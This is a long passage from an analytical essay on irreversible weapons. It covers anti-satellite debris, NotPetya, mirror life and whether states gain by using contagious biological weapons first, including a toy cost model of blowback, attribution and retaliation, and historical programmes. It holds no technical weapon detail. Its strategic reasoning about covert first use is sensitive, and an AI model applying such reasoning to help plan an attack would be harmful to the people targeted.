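Irreversibility also matters after the fighting starts. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling described the power to hurt as bargaining power, and argued that it works mainly through damage still to come. A government has a reason to make concessions while an enemy could still destroy one of its cities. Once the city is destroyed, the enemy can no longer offer to spare it in exchange. For this reason Schelling took an interest in McNamara's suggestion, in a June 1962 speech, that the United States should aim at military forces in a nuclear war and hold back from attacking cities. The Soviet government would then have a reason to stop fighting, to save its surviving cities.

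An attacker who uses force to make an opponent give something up must be able to stop when the opponent complies. Conventional bombing allows this. The United States suspended its bombing of North Vietnam for 37 days from December 1965 to see whether Hanoi would negotiate, and resumed when it did not. In Korea, the two sides kept fighting for two years while their negotiators talked, and both kept the war within limits that the other could recognise.

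A government cannot recall a missile it has fired, but after firing five of its hundred missiles it can still bargain by offering not to fire the rest. The main obstacle to bargaining is speed. Schelling worried that missiles could compress a catastrophic war into the time a man can stay awake, which would leave leaders hardly any time to think, let alone exchange offers.

A process that continues by itself is much worse for bargaining, because the attacker cannot promise to end it. The victim gains nothing by giving in, so it may keep fighting or retaliate when it would otherwise have settled. The attacker also cannot demonstrate the weapon on a small scale and then wait for a reply. An attacker that alone held a reliable remedy could offer it in exchange for concessions, but the effect would then not be irreversible in the sense used here, because the attacker could stop it.

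Threatening to use such a weapon may still help a state before it carries out the threat. Some strategists have even imagined doomsday threats meant to work because nobody could call them off.

### Debris from anti-satellite weapons

A missile that destroys a satellite leaves fragments in orbit, which can damage any country's satellites, including the attacker's. In 1978 Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA showed that collisions between objects in orbit could eventually create fragments faster than the atmosphere removed them. The number of fragments would then keep growing even if nobody launched anything again.

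An anti-satellite weapon can leave debris in orbit for weeks or for decades, depending heavily on the target's altitude. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites about 860 kilometres up and created more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track, most of which were still in orbit fifteen years later. The United States destroyed a failing satellite at about 250 kilometres in 2008, and most of the debris fell back into the atmosphere within weeks. When Russia destroyed an old satellite at about 480 kilometres in November 2021, the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter in their docked spacecraft. Most of those fragments burned up within about three years.

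Some evidence suggests that the debris restrains states. No state is publicly known to have destroyed another's satellite with a missile, although several have shown that they could. The United States gave up destructive tests of such missiles in April 2022, and that December 155 countries voted for a UN resolution calling on others to do the same. Russia and China voted against it. States also have alternatives they can switch off. For example, Russian forces have jammed satellite navigation signals around Ukraine, and the signals return when the jamming stops.

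It is hard to tell how much of this restraint comes from the debris, because attacking a satellite could also start or widen a war. The tests show that governments will accept some lasting harm to a shared environment, at least when they expect other countries to bear much of it.

### NotPetya

NotPetya was malicious software that spread between computers without further instructions. On 27 June 2017 it entered Ukrainian companies through an update to a widely used accounting program, and within hours it had reached firms in many other countries. In February 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military, but Moscow denied responsibility. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at about 10 billion dollars. The Russian state oil company Rosneft also reported an attack at the time.

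NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not help because the attackers had no working way to restore the files. A victim may pay a criminal who holds the key and can offer to undo the damage, but NotPetya's victims had nobody to bargain with. This is roughly the bargaining problem that Schelling's argument predicts.

Yet much of the damage was repairable. The Danish shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, helped by a copy of crucial network data that survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the machine holding it. The software spread by itself and nobody could recall it, but it did not permanently disable most of the organisations it hit or shift the balance of power between states.

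NotPetya suggests that governments may use weapons they cannot control. If the attribution is correct, Russia released software that could spread well beyond Ukraine, and either misjudged how far it would go or did not much care. The public evidence does not settle which. The United States publicly blamed Russia and imposed sanctions months after the attack. The spread had ended and most systems were working again, so Washington had little reason to hurry. It might have responded differently if the damage had still been growing.

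### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. Mirror life, which does not currently exist, would consist of organisms made from the opposite forms. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues think scientists might be able to create it in ten to thirty years (*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, RAND, November 2026).

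In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), along with a 299-page technical report. They feared that immune systems and natural predators would fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which might then cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. According to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), treatments for people would be extremely difficult to develop and distribute, and protecting every affected species would probably be impossible. The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working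 towards the technology they were now warning against.

If the warning is right, mirror bacteria could not be recalled once released, would spread on their own and would do irreparable damage. Critics doubt several steps in that argument. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, says that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science", as *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026) reports. Others question whether the organisms could survive in the wild at all. According to a modelling study described in Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life*, survival outside a laboratory may be much harder than assumed in some warnings, because suitable nutrients would be scarce.

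Many members of the group behind the warning initially believed that mirror bacteria would not survive outside the laboratory, but changed their minds while preparing the report, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. That makes it harder to argue that they set out to raise an alarm, though they could still be wrong. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (2026), a commentary from the National University of Singapore, accepts that many of the feared effects are extrapolations, and that scientists cannot confirm some of them without creating the organisms.

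This is close to the situation Arrow and Fisher had in mind. Scientists who hold off can reconsider if the danger proves to be exaggerated, but they may not be able to reverse a mistake if they go ahead. Waiting also seems to give up little, because WHO sees few benefits in mirror organisms beyond scientific curiosity and thinks chemical methods could supply the useful mirror molecules without them.

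A ban would sacrifice more if it also stopped research on the mirror-image molecules themselves, which have medical uses, partly because the body breaks them down slowly. Zhu (2025) raised this issue in *Nature*, in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, and the biochemist Sven Klussmann has warned against restricting research too early, according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*. A British expert roundtable in January 2025, summarised in the UK Government's *Mirror life*, called for a clear distinction between mirror components and anything able to reproduce itself. This distinction addresses part of the disagreement, but scientists still disagree about how early in the research a ban should apply, because some techniques are used for both.

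By late 2026 there were some limits on the research, but no binding global ban. The most concrete limit is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released eight days later, which prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the U.S. government has listed as a concern. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and stopping all such research would take further legislation, according to the policy. International measures are mostly recommendations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* proposes a global forum to agree on red lines, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium, according to the Singapore commentary.

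A state might still want mirror bacteria as a weapon. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, warns that some might pursue them because they reject the scientific warnings or believe they could control the result. But it is unclear what a state would gain by getting them first. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage, while mirror bacteria appear to offer no substantial benefit. An organism that spread as widely as the warning suggests would also reach the country that released it, and having its own mirror bacteria would not protect a state against a rival's.

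The argument for haste is unusually clear here. Kalra and colleagues argue that prevention must come before the first organism exists, because containment might become impossible as soon as an experiment succeeds. They also expect few reliable warning signs. A government that accepted this might be tempted to attack a suspected laboratory, but the attack could release the organism if it already existed, and might otherwise persuade the rival to hide its next programme better.

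Kalra and colleagues recommend acting early through cooperation, above all with China. They think secrecy would be unworkable and destabilising, and that the United States should commit not to develop mirror life even if it suspects others are doing so. The commitment makes sense because an American programme would add another possible source of the same disaster. A similar commitment would be harder to justify for a weapon that gave its owner a real advantage, because a state that held back could fall behind for good.

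Advanced AI could leave less time for such agreements. According to the Singapore commentary, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that a model more capable than any then available could considerably speed up the creation of a mirror bacterium. If he is right, a government could be less reassured that a rival has no programme now, because the rival could start later and still finish quickly.

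## Contagious weapons: would a state gain by using them first?

It is hard to see what a state would gain from mirror bacteria, but governments have developed ordinary contagious diseases, including smallpox and plague, as weapons. Presumably some of them expected an advantage. The argument that a state would gain by using such a weapon first has four steps:

1. A contagious agent does damage that the victim cannot contain.
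2. The user can protect itself, for example by vaccinating its own people beforehand.
3. The victim cannot retaliate effectively, because it does not know whom to blame or is too badly hurt.
4. First use therefore pays, and a state that suspects a rival of preparing it should act before the rival does.

The political scientist Yelena Biberman comes close to this argument, though she means it as a warning. In *The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare* (2021), she predicted that new technology would remove the drawbacks that had made biological weapons impractical, and that most users would attack covertly. She calls genetically engineered weapons "nearly impossible to deter" in a later article for the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*. She argues that they could take countless forms, and that a victim might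 not notice the attack at first or ever learn who was responsible.

James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, worries slightly less about states than about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents. He thinks a government would have trouble keeping its own population from getting sick and would have to fear retaliation. In the fullest analysis, *Pathogens as Weapons* (2004), Gregory Koblentz argues that biological weapons strongly favour the attacker and are hard to deter, but that their effects are too uncertain for a state to rely on.

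### Can the victim contain the damage?

An attacker needs only one agent, while a defender has to prepare for many, and most vaccines work against a single disease. When Koblentz wrote, it typically took eight to ten years to develop a new vaccine for biological defence, and two or three to turn a pathogen into a weapon.

This advantage depends on surprise, and Koblentz calls that dependence the weapon's Achilles' heel. A government that learns in time which disease its rival has prepared can stockpile vaccine, immunise the people most at risk and tell doctors what to look for.

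Defence can also work after a disease has begun to spread. In early 1972 a pilgrim returning from the Middle East brought smallpox to Yugoslavia, where doctors had not seen a case for about forty years. The authorities sealed off villages, quarantined thousands of people and vaccinated about 18 million, most of the population. The outbreak ended within about two months, after 175 cases and 35 deaths. But a smallpox vaccine already existed. Mass vaccination against COVID-19 began only about a year after the first known cases, and the disease killed millions.

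The first step is therefore true for some agents and some victims, and is most plausible when the disease is new or the victim has no reason to expect it.

The same uncertainty is a problem for the attacker. Koblentz points out that biological weapons have delayed and variable effects, and that no military has enough experience with them to predict the results. Biberman thinks engineered weapons could overcome this, and that their effects "may be assured, immediate, and massive". That seems too strong for a contagious agent. Even a fast epidemic takes days or weeks to build, and a government could not test how the disease spreads through a large population without starting an epidemic. A planner might not know whether an attack would kill thousands of people or millions.

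### Blowback and secret immunisation

The most obvious objection to the second step is blowback, the harm a weapon does to its user's own side. The bioethicists Emma Curran and Nir Eyal develop this objection in an essay for Paxton's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), a collection from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. They consider only the worst case, a highly lethal and transmissible agent that evades immunity. Such a disease would probably reach the country that released it, including its leaders, even if the target were on the other side of the world.

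Curran and Eyal argue that if every government knew this, a threat to release the disease would not be believable, so the weapon would be useless as a deterrent. A state would also have no need to match a stockpile that its rival could not sensibly use. The weapon would bring its owner little benefit, and it could be stolen or released by accident. They propose telling all governments this, because each may understand it privately without knowing that the others do.

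A vaccine would reduce a state's losses from its own contagious weapon. Curran and Eyal imagine a state that gives everyone a vaccine that is 97 percent effective, and they note that 3 percent of its people could still die. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the disease would infect and kill everyone the vaccine failed to protect. But even a tenth of that toll would be about a million deaths in the United States and four million in China. They concede that a state facing genocide might accept such losses, and that an even better vaccine could make an attack attractive. Improving vaccines beyond a certain point could therefore increase the danger of biological war.

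Vaccinating a whole country in secret would be very hard. In December 2002 the United States openly announced a plan to vaccinate nearly a million soldiers, health workers and officials against smallpox before the expected war with Iraq. The military vaccinated more than 500,000 people, but Koblentz reports that by late 2003 fewer than 40,000 civilians had received the vaccine, less than a tenth of the 440,000 the government wanted. A government that can compel vaccination would reach more people, but foreign doctors, journalists and intelligence services would have many chances to notice.

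If they did notice, the rival could start its own vaccinations, which would reduce the value of the attack, or put its forces on alert. It might also mistake a defensive campaign for preparation for an attack. The American campaign was defensive, but from outside the two would have looked much the same. This is the most dangerous of Jervis's four situations.

A state could not be sure that its vaccine would work, either. It could test whether the vaccine produced an immune response, but not how well the vaccine would work after the pathogen had infected millions of people and mutated. Vaccines against COVID-19 became much less effective at preventing infection as new variants appeared, though they continued to prevent many deaths.

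Curran and Eyal's argument is weaker for a government that cares mainly about itself. Vaccinating a few thousand officials and their families would be far easier to hide than vaccinating a nation. The leaders would then risk their economy, their army and perhaps their hold on power, but not their own lives. How much blowback restrains such a government depends on how much it needs its people.

Some countries might also feel safer than others even without a vaccine. Curran and Eyal mention islands, rich countries with good hospitals, and governments able to impose a very long shutdown. China's experience with COVID-19 suggests that a shutdown protects a country only while it lasts. Strict controls kept deaths low for almost three years, but when the government lifted them in December 2022, the virus infected most of the population within weeks. A state that released a lasting disease would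 need a way to reopen safely.

In theory, a state could avoid blowback with an agent that harmed only its enemy's population. Curran and Eyal doubt that anyone could develop one in the foreseeable future. Fearon also thinks it would be hard, because of human genetic variation and the complexity of immune systems, but he does not rule it out.

### What a disease leaves intact

The third step fails against a state with secure nuclear forces. A disease does not damage missiles, and the crew of a submarine already at sea would not catch it from people on land. The victim might be badly weakened, but it could still destroy the attacker's cities. Its government would also have much more time to decide how to respond than in a missile attack. In Schelling's terms, a contagious agent is therefore closer to a "good" weapon than a "bad" one.

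Biberman suggests that an engineered agent could be militarily decisive because it might harm a country's leaders as well as its civilians. But to prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to incapacitate everyone with the authority to order it before any of them did so, and a contagious disease spreads too unevenly to do that reliably. A much better reason to expect no retaliation is that the victim might not be able to identify the attacker.

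Biological weapons might be more useful against conventional forces. Koblentz thinks their greatest military value may be in disrupting bases, supply lines and reinforcements, and American planners have worried that such attacks could delay their forces in the Middle East or Northeast Asia. Contagion is mostly a disadvantage in these attacks, because the attacker's own troops may soon have to enter the same area.

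A state that fears a rival's contagious agent might instead want to destroy it before the rival can use it. This would be harder than destroying a missile silo, which stays in one place. According to Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), countries have rarely kept stockpiles of biological weapons. The larger programmes relied on plants that could produce the weapons when needed, and much of the research looks like civilian science. The military case for pre-emption is weak because an attacker could bomb a dozen laboratories and still not know whether it had removed the threat.

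Governments may attack even when their intelligence is uncertain. On 20 August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which officials believed was helping al-Qaeda develop chemical weapons. Some members of the administration doubted the intelligence. Koblentz quotes the national security adviser, Sandy Berger, asking what the administration would say if it spared the plant and terrorists then released nerve gas in the New York subway. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because it believed Iraq had biological weapons, but it found none. A government that cannot find hidden weapons may even conclude that it has to fight a larger war to remove the regime.

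### What first use would cost

Blowback and the risk of retaliation both add to F, the loss from going first, in the earlier threshold p > F/S. For a contagious agent,

F = b + aR,

where b is the loss from blowback, a is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, and R is the cost of the retaliation that would follow. The table uses invented numbers, with R = 90 and S = 100.

| The state's position | b | a | F | Threshold F/S |
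|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the disease and fairly easy to identify | 30 | 0.5 | 75 | 0.75 |
| Protected, but as easy to identify | 5 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Exposed, but hard to identify | 30 | 0.1 | 39 | 0.39 |
| Protected and hard to identify | 5 | 0.1 | 14 | 0.14 |
| Protected, but the protection gives it away | 5 | 0.9 | 86 | 0.86 |

Vaccinating most of the population beforehand with an effective vaccine would reduce b the most. Large stocks of a treatment and the ability to close the borders for a long time would also help. The value of a would fall if the epidemic looked natural, if many other states could have caused it, or if investigators had poor methods for tracing it. With these numbers, the attacker would reduce its losses more by becoming harder to identify than by protecting its population, because retaliation is so much worse than blowback.

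The last row shows why the two are hard to combine. If a country vaccinates its people against a rare disease shortly before it appears everywhere else, that country will be the first suspect. In the example, protecting the population reduces the state's losses by 25, but the added suspicion raises them by 36 compared with the second row, so the state ends up worse off than if it had done nothing to protect itself. The suspicion could be wrong, since a country might be spared because it is remote or well prepared, but a government planning a secret attack could hardly count on others to accept that explanation.

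These thresholds also assume that going first would prevent the rival's attack, as a successful disarming strike would. A contagious agent might prevent very little of it. If first use averts only a share d of the damage, the condition becomes

p > F/(dS).

For the protected and hidden state, with F = 14, the threshold is 0.14 if first use prevents the whole attack and 0.70 if it prevents a fifth of it. These figures somewhat overstate the difference, because a rival that was going to attack anyway cannot fire the same missiles again in retaliation. But if first use prevents none of the attack, it is not worthwhile as self-defence, however much the state fears being attacked. The main weakness in the fourth step is that a state expecting a nuclear attack does not become safer by starting an epidemic.

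A state might still use a contagious agent to gain something, such as territory or victory in a war it has already begun. It would then compare the gain with F, whether or not it feared an attack. If F is 75, only an enormous gain would be worth it, but if F is 14, a modest one might be. F is also lower if the victim cannot do much in return. With b = 5 and R = 10, F is at most 15 even if everyone knows who was responsible.

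### A weapon that depends on surprise

This suggests that the states to worry about are those that want to change the status quo by force. Koblentz reaches the same conclusion by arguing that an attacker can choose the time and place and prepare for retaliation in advance. A defender that has to strike back at short notice has neither advantage, so its threat to retaliate is less reliable. Koblentz adds that in the twentieth century the state that started a war was always the first to use lethal chemical weapons in it. This pattern fits the conclusion, though few wars have involved chemical weapons, and those weapons are not contagious.

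The need for surprise also makes biological weapons poor deterrents. A government that described its weapon clearly enough to frighten a rival would also help the rival prepare a defence, but a weapon kept secret cannot deter anyone. In the late 1960s, North Korea's leaders reportedly behaved aggressively because they believed their new chemical and biological weapons would deter a strong American response. The Americans did not know about the weapons and reacted forcefully, which led North Korea to moderate its behaviour.

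Not everyone accepts this. The political scientist Susan Martin argued in 2002 that biological weapons would let even small states deter great powers. Biberman similarly predicts that states without nuclear weapons would reveal their engineered biological weapons to deter attack, while nuclear-armed states would conceal theirs. The record so far gives little support to her prediction about states without nuclear weapons. Cross and Carus find that only two countries, the United States and Egypt, have ever publicly disclosed an active programme. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned developing and possessing these weapons since 1975, so a state that disclosed them would be admitting that it had broken international law, or at least a very widely accepted rule.

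A weapon that works poorly as a threat is mainly useful to a state that intends to use it. Still, not every programme was a plan for attack. Some governments wanted the means to retaliate and kept quiet about it.

### What governments have done

According to Cross and Carus, Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War are the only large-scale use of biological weapons in modern times. China had no comparable weapons and could not do much damage to Japan's cities, so R, as defined above, was small. Japan never made a comparable attack on the United States, which could have retaliated heavily. Fear of retaliation is one possible reason, but distance and technical problems may also explain it.

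The Japanese attacks also harmed Japan's own troops. During a 1942 campaign in eastern China, they moved into areas that their own side had contaminated. The historian Sheldon Harris cites a captured Japanese soldier who said that more than 10,000 fell ill and about 1,700 died. The evidence for these figures is thin, but they illustrate how such weapons can harm even an attacker with trained specialists and full control over the timing.

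Britain and the United States developed biological weapons during the Second World War, mainly to retaliate if Germany used them first. Germany never did, and the Allies had greatly overestimated its programme. Hitler had forbidden work on offensive biological weapons, although the SS pursued it. Western governments seem to have had no idea how large the Japanese programme was. Cross and Carus think that poor intelligence about Germany was more a justification for the American programme than a cause of it, because influential scientists already wanted to explore a new kind of warfare.

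The Allied case is the closest historical test of whether fear of a rival's biological weapons leads to first use. Both sides had reason to fear the other, and neither attacked with disease. But fear of retaliation was only one of several restraints. Biberman cites Jeanne Guillemin's study of why armies in that war did not use chemical weapons on the battlefield. Besides retaliation, the study lists legal limits, public opinion and technical drawbacks. A similar mix of restraints probably applied to biological weapons.

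The American programme continued after the war until President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. In public he cited their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Less publicly, his government worried that biological weapons would be cheap enough for many other countries to acquire, and saw no need for them because its nuclear arsenal could already threaten cities and deter biological attack. Biberman adds that Nixon hoped the announcement would soften criticism of American tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

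Schelling later called biological weapons "ridiculous weapons" that nobody would want even if the other side foolishly acquired them. Koblentz objects that this generalises from an unusual case, because the United States gave up weapons that added little to the strongest arsenal in the world. A weaker or more aggressive state could judge differently.

The Soviet Union judged differently, although it too had a vast nuclear arsenal. It greatly expanded its programme shortly after the American decision and continued it in secret after signing the convention. The programme lasted more than six decades and employed tens of thousands of people. Koblentz observes that agents able to cause epidemics, such as smallpox and plague, suit attacks on an enemy's population, where immediate and precise results matter less. Kenneth Alibek, a senior official in the programme who went to the United States in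 1992, said that Soviet planners intended contagious agents for distant targets such as American cities. The distance would have reduced, or at least delayed, the spread of disease back to the Soviet Union.

The political scientist John Steinbruner speculated that Soviet planners might have had another purpose, which was to weaken the urban population of Western Europe so that an army could occupy the region. Soviet soldiers would then have entered an epidemic close to their own borders. Cross and Carus report that evidence of any Soviet doctrine is so sparse that the military may not have had one for the battlefield.

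If Alibek is right, the Soviet weapons may have been meant for a war that was already nuclear. Ellsberg's baseline loss, L, helps explain why using them then could have seemed rational, since a government that already expected to lose most of its cities might see the extra harm from an epidemic as small. In that case, the programme would not be evidence that Moscow expected to gain by using disease first in a crisis.

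Cross and Carus take states' limited use of biological weapons as evidence that the weapons have little military value. This evidence is weak on its own, because fear of retaliation could also explain the limited use. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and hardly anyone concludes that nuclear weapons are useless. The argument is stronger when combined with the small size of most biological weapons programmes, since governments have spent far more on nuclear weapons that they also did not use. Fearon finds no consensus on why states have used biological weapons so little. He also notes that Koblentz's 2009 book *Living Weapons* gave several reasons to expect more use, which has not happened so far.

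### Is a biological arms race likely?

Paxton and Jaime Yassif's introduction to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's essays cites the most comprehensive public count of suspected biological weapons programmes, published by Carus in 2017. Since 1915, governments or analysts have suspected 44 countries of pursuing these weapons. Of these, 23 had a programme or probably did, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. Suspicion was therefore wrong, or at least premature, in almost half the cases, and a state that attacked every suspect would have made many terrible mistakes.

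Cross and Carus find that the number of offensive programmes active at one time peaked at ten in the late 1970s. Most had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Koblentz, using an American government report from 2002, found that the number of suspected states rose from four in 1972 to thirteen. Koblentz's figures include states under suspicion at the time, while Cross and Carus had two more decades of evidence about which programmes were real.

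In April 2025 the US government judged that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes and that Iran still intended to do research for offensive purposes. It also raised concerns about some Chinese activities. Even counting Iran and China, that is only four states.

Cross and Carus therefore consider a biological arms race "highly unlikely". In the classic arms races, rivals could count each other's battleships or missiles and build more. Biological programmes are secret, often have no stockpile to count, and do not need to match the other side's weapons to deter it. Suspecting that other states have biological weapons does not always lead a state to start its own programme. Russia has spent years accusing the United States and others of developing them, and there is no evidence that this has led any country to start one. Cross and Carus also expect the experience of COVID-19 to discourage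 governments from releasing anything contagious. They think states are more likely to use biological weapons for assassination or sabotage, which do not require an epidemic.

They reject the idea that scientific progress by itself will create demand for these weapons, and past progress in biology has not produced a matching rise in programmes. That is reasonable evidence against an automatic arms race, but it is less informative about a particular advance that reduced both b and a. Better vaccines and harder-to-trace agents, perhaps developed with AI, could make first use attractive to a state that had previously rejected it.

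The count of programmes may also be too low. Cross and Carus themselves argue that intelligence agencies mostly cannot detect small covert programmes, and that American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet one near the end of the Cold War. If agencies could miss much of a programme of tens of thousands of people, they could easily miss a fifty-person laboratory.

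## Identifying the attacker: suspicion, retaliation and mistaken escalation

If intelligence agencies miss a secret biological weapons programme, the first sign may be an outbreak, and the victim will then have to work out who caused it. Deterrence by punishment depends on identifying the attacker, because a state that expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. Radar and satellites can trace a missile to its launch site within minutes, but doctors may not recognise an epidemic until weeks after the first infections. Even then, an attack can look much like a natural outbreak or a laboratory accident.

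Before retaliating against a foreign government, the victim needs to know whether someone released the disease deliberately, who did it, and whether that government ordered it. Evidence that settles one of these questions often leaves the others open.

### What the evidence can show

Investigators usually begin with epidemiology, working out who fell ill, where and when. *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era* (Pilch and Pomper, 2020) describes how investigators then look for an ordinary explanation, such as people moving into an area where infected animals live, or a change in the weather bringing the animals closer to people. A disease that appears far from its usual range without such an explanation is suspicious, but the explanation may take time to find. In 1977 Rift Valley fever broke out in Egypt, far from the countries where it normally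 occurred, and Egyptian newspapers blamed Israel. According to an essay on biological attack from the Hoover Institution, investigators eventually concluded that the Aswan Dam had changed the movements of the animals that carry the disease.

Genetic evidence can show what a pathogen is related to, and sometimes that it has spent years in storage. Many viruses accumulate mutations as they spread, so a virus that closely matches a sample from decades earlier has probably not been circulating in the meantime. Pilch and Pomper call this "frozen evolution". An influenza strain that appeared in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from around 1950, and many virologists concluded that it had been stored in a freezer and released, perhaps through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. The genome could not show who had stored the virus or whether anyone had released it deliberately.

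Intelligence is the best source on intent. An intercepted order would be much stronger evidence against a government than any pathogen's genome, but an agency may have to expose its source to convince anyone else.

In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. Nobody doubted that the attack was deliberate, because the sender said so in the letters. Within weeks scientists had identified a strain used mostly in American laboratories, but some news reports were linking the letters to Iraq. The FBI did not name its suspect until 2008. He was a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, and he killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a National Research Council panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

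### Sverdlovsk and COVID-19

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, but some prominent American scientists found the Soviet account plausible, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson took a team to the city. They mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. The wind had blown along that strip on 2 April, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line.

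Outsiders could not collect convincing epidemiological evidence until 13 years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, so the team relied partly on interviews and on tissue samples that local pathologists had kept. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the victims' locations showed where the spores had reached. A contagious disease would have been harder to trace. If the spores had drifted across a border, the cover-up could have led to conflict between states, because a government hiding an accident looks much like one hiding an attack.

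The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved, although scientists have studied it more intensively than almost any other outbreak. Many of the first known patients had links to a market in Wuhan that sold live animals, which suggests a natural origin, but nobody has found an infected animal that could have passed on the virus. Wuhan also has a laboratory that studied related viruses, so an accident is conceivable. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. In June 2025 a WHO expert group said the available evidence favoured a natural origin, but the group could not exclude a laboratory leak, partly because China had not supplied information it requested.

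Investigators have agreed much more about intent. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon. Investigators can therefore rule out an attack with some confidence even when they disagree about most other questions.

### When the attacker expects to escape blame

If attribution is unreliable, a government may think it can use a disease as a weapon without being punished. In the earlier calculation, a lower chance of identification did more than a vaccine to make first use attractive. But an attacker cannot be sure of staying anonymous, because everyone who worked on the weapon would have to keep the secret for life. Defectors eventually revealed much of the Soviet programme. The risk of exposure matters less to leaders who care mainly about the next few years, or who expect the victim's anger to fade before the evidence emerges.

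The Hoover essay uses the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie to show how much proof a government might want. The bomb killed 270 people in December 1988, and prosecutors charged two Libyans almost three years later. Resources are another obstacle. NTI's *A Spreading Plague* (2019), a report on an international exercise, describes divisions over how much attention and money to devote to finding the perpetrators, even when the aim is to deter future attacks.

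Identifying the attacker does not guarantee a severe punishment. In March 2018 Britain took eight days to blame Russia for poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent. Britain and its allies then expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats. In *How the US and Europe can deter and respond*, Dickinson, Arick and Lander Finch (2025) nevertheless expect Russia to keep using chemical weapons in Europe over the next five to ten years, though they think it is less likely to use biological ones. Better forensic science would do little to deter a government that already expects to be caught and considers the punishment tolerable.

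### When the victim blames the wrong country

The opposite error is to mistake a natural outbreak or an accident for an attack. Pilch and Pomper fear that such a mistake could lead to nuclear war. They think North Korea already expects to be a target and would treat a new outbreak as deliberate until someone proved otherwise. It falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons in the Korean War.

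Investigators then fail to settle the question, or get it wrong. A detector might react to something harmless in the air, for example. Someone else may also exploit the confusion. Pilch and Pomper imagine militants in Kashmir claiming a natural outbreak as their own attack, and note that people at first suspected terrorism when plague broke out in western India in 1994. A terrorist group could even release a disease, hoping the victim would blame a rival state and retaliate.

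Nuclear doctrine makes wrongly blaming a rival much more dangerous. Several nuclear-armed states have reserved the right to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, without explaining how they would establish that an attack had happened. Their leaders would have to decide under pressure, perhaps in the middle of a war, and might overlook the original evidence as they argued. If they retaliated, the innocent rival would see an unprovoked nuclear attack and might respond in kind.

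Tularemia, a disease carried by rodents, struck both armies around Stalingrad in 1942. Most experts think the fighting disrupted the grain harvest, so infected rodents multiplied and passed the disease to the soldiers. But some former Soviet weapons scientists have called the outbreak a Soviet attack. If people who worked in the Soviet weapons programme can believe this decades later, a government could easily reach a similar belief within weeks of an outbreak.

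A calculation with invented numbers shows why the timing of an outbreak matters. Suppose that one unusual outbreak in a thousand is an attack, and that investigators find suspicious signs in 90 percent of attacks and 5 percent of natural outbreaks. If they find such signs, the probability of an attack is

(0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02.

Now suppose that the outbreak happens during a military crisis, and officials believe that one such outbreak in ten would be an attack. The same signs now imply a probability of an attack of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or about 0.67. Officials now think an attack is probable, when before they thought it very unlikely, although the evidence is no stronger. If they are also 70 percent sure which country would have done it, the chance that they would retaliate against the right one is 0.67 × 0.70, or about 0.47.

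The Hoover essay describes a crisis of this kind by moving the influenza of 1918 into a modern war. The United States is mobilising against a country that has invaded its neighbour when soldiers at Fort Riley in Kansas come down with what looks like flu. Within a couple of months, more than a million Americans are dead. The enemy did not cause the outbreak, but it has experimented with biological weapons, and the FBI catches two of its agents bringing a different pathogen into the country. The pressure for nuclear retaliation would be extreme.

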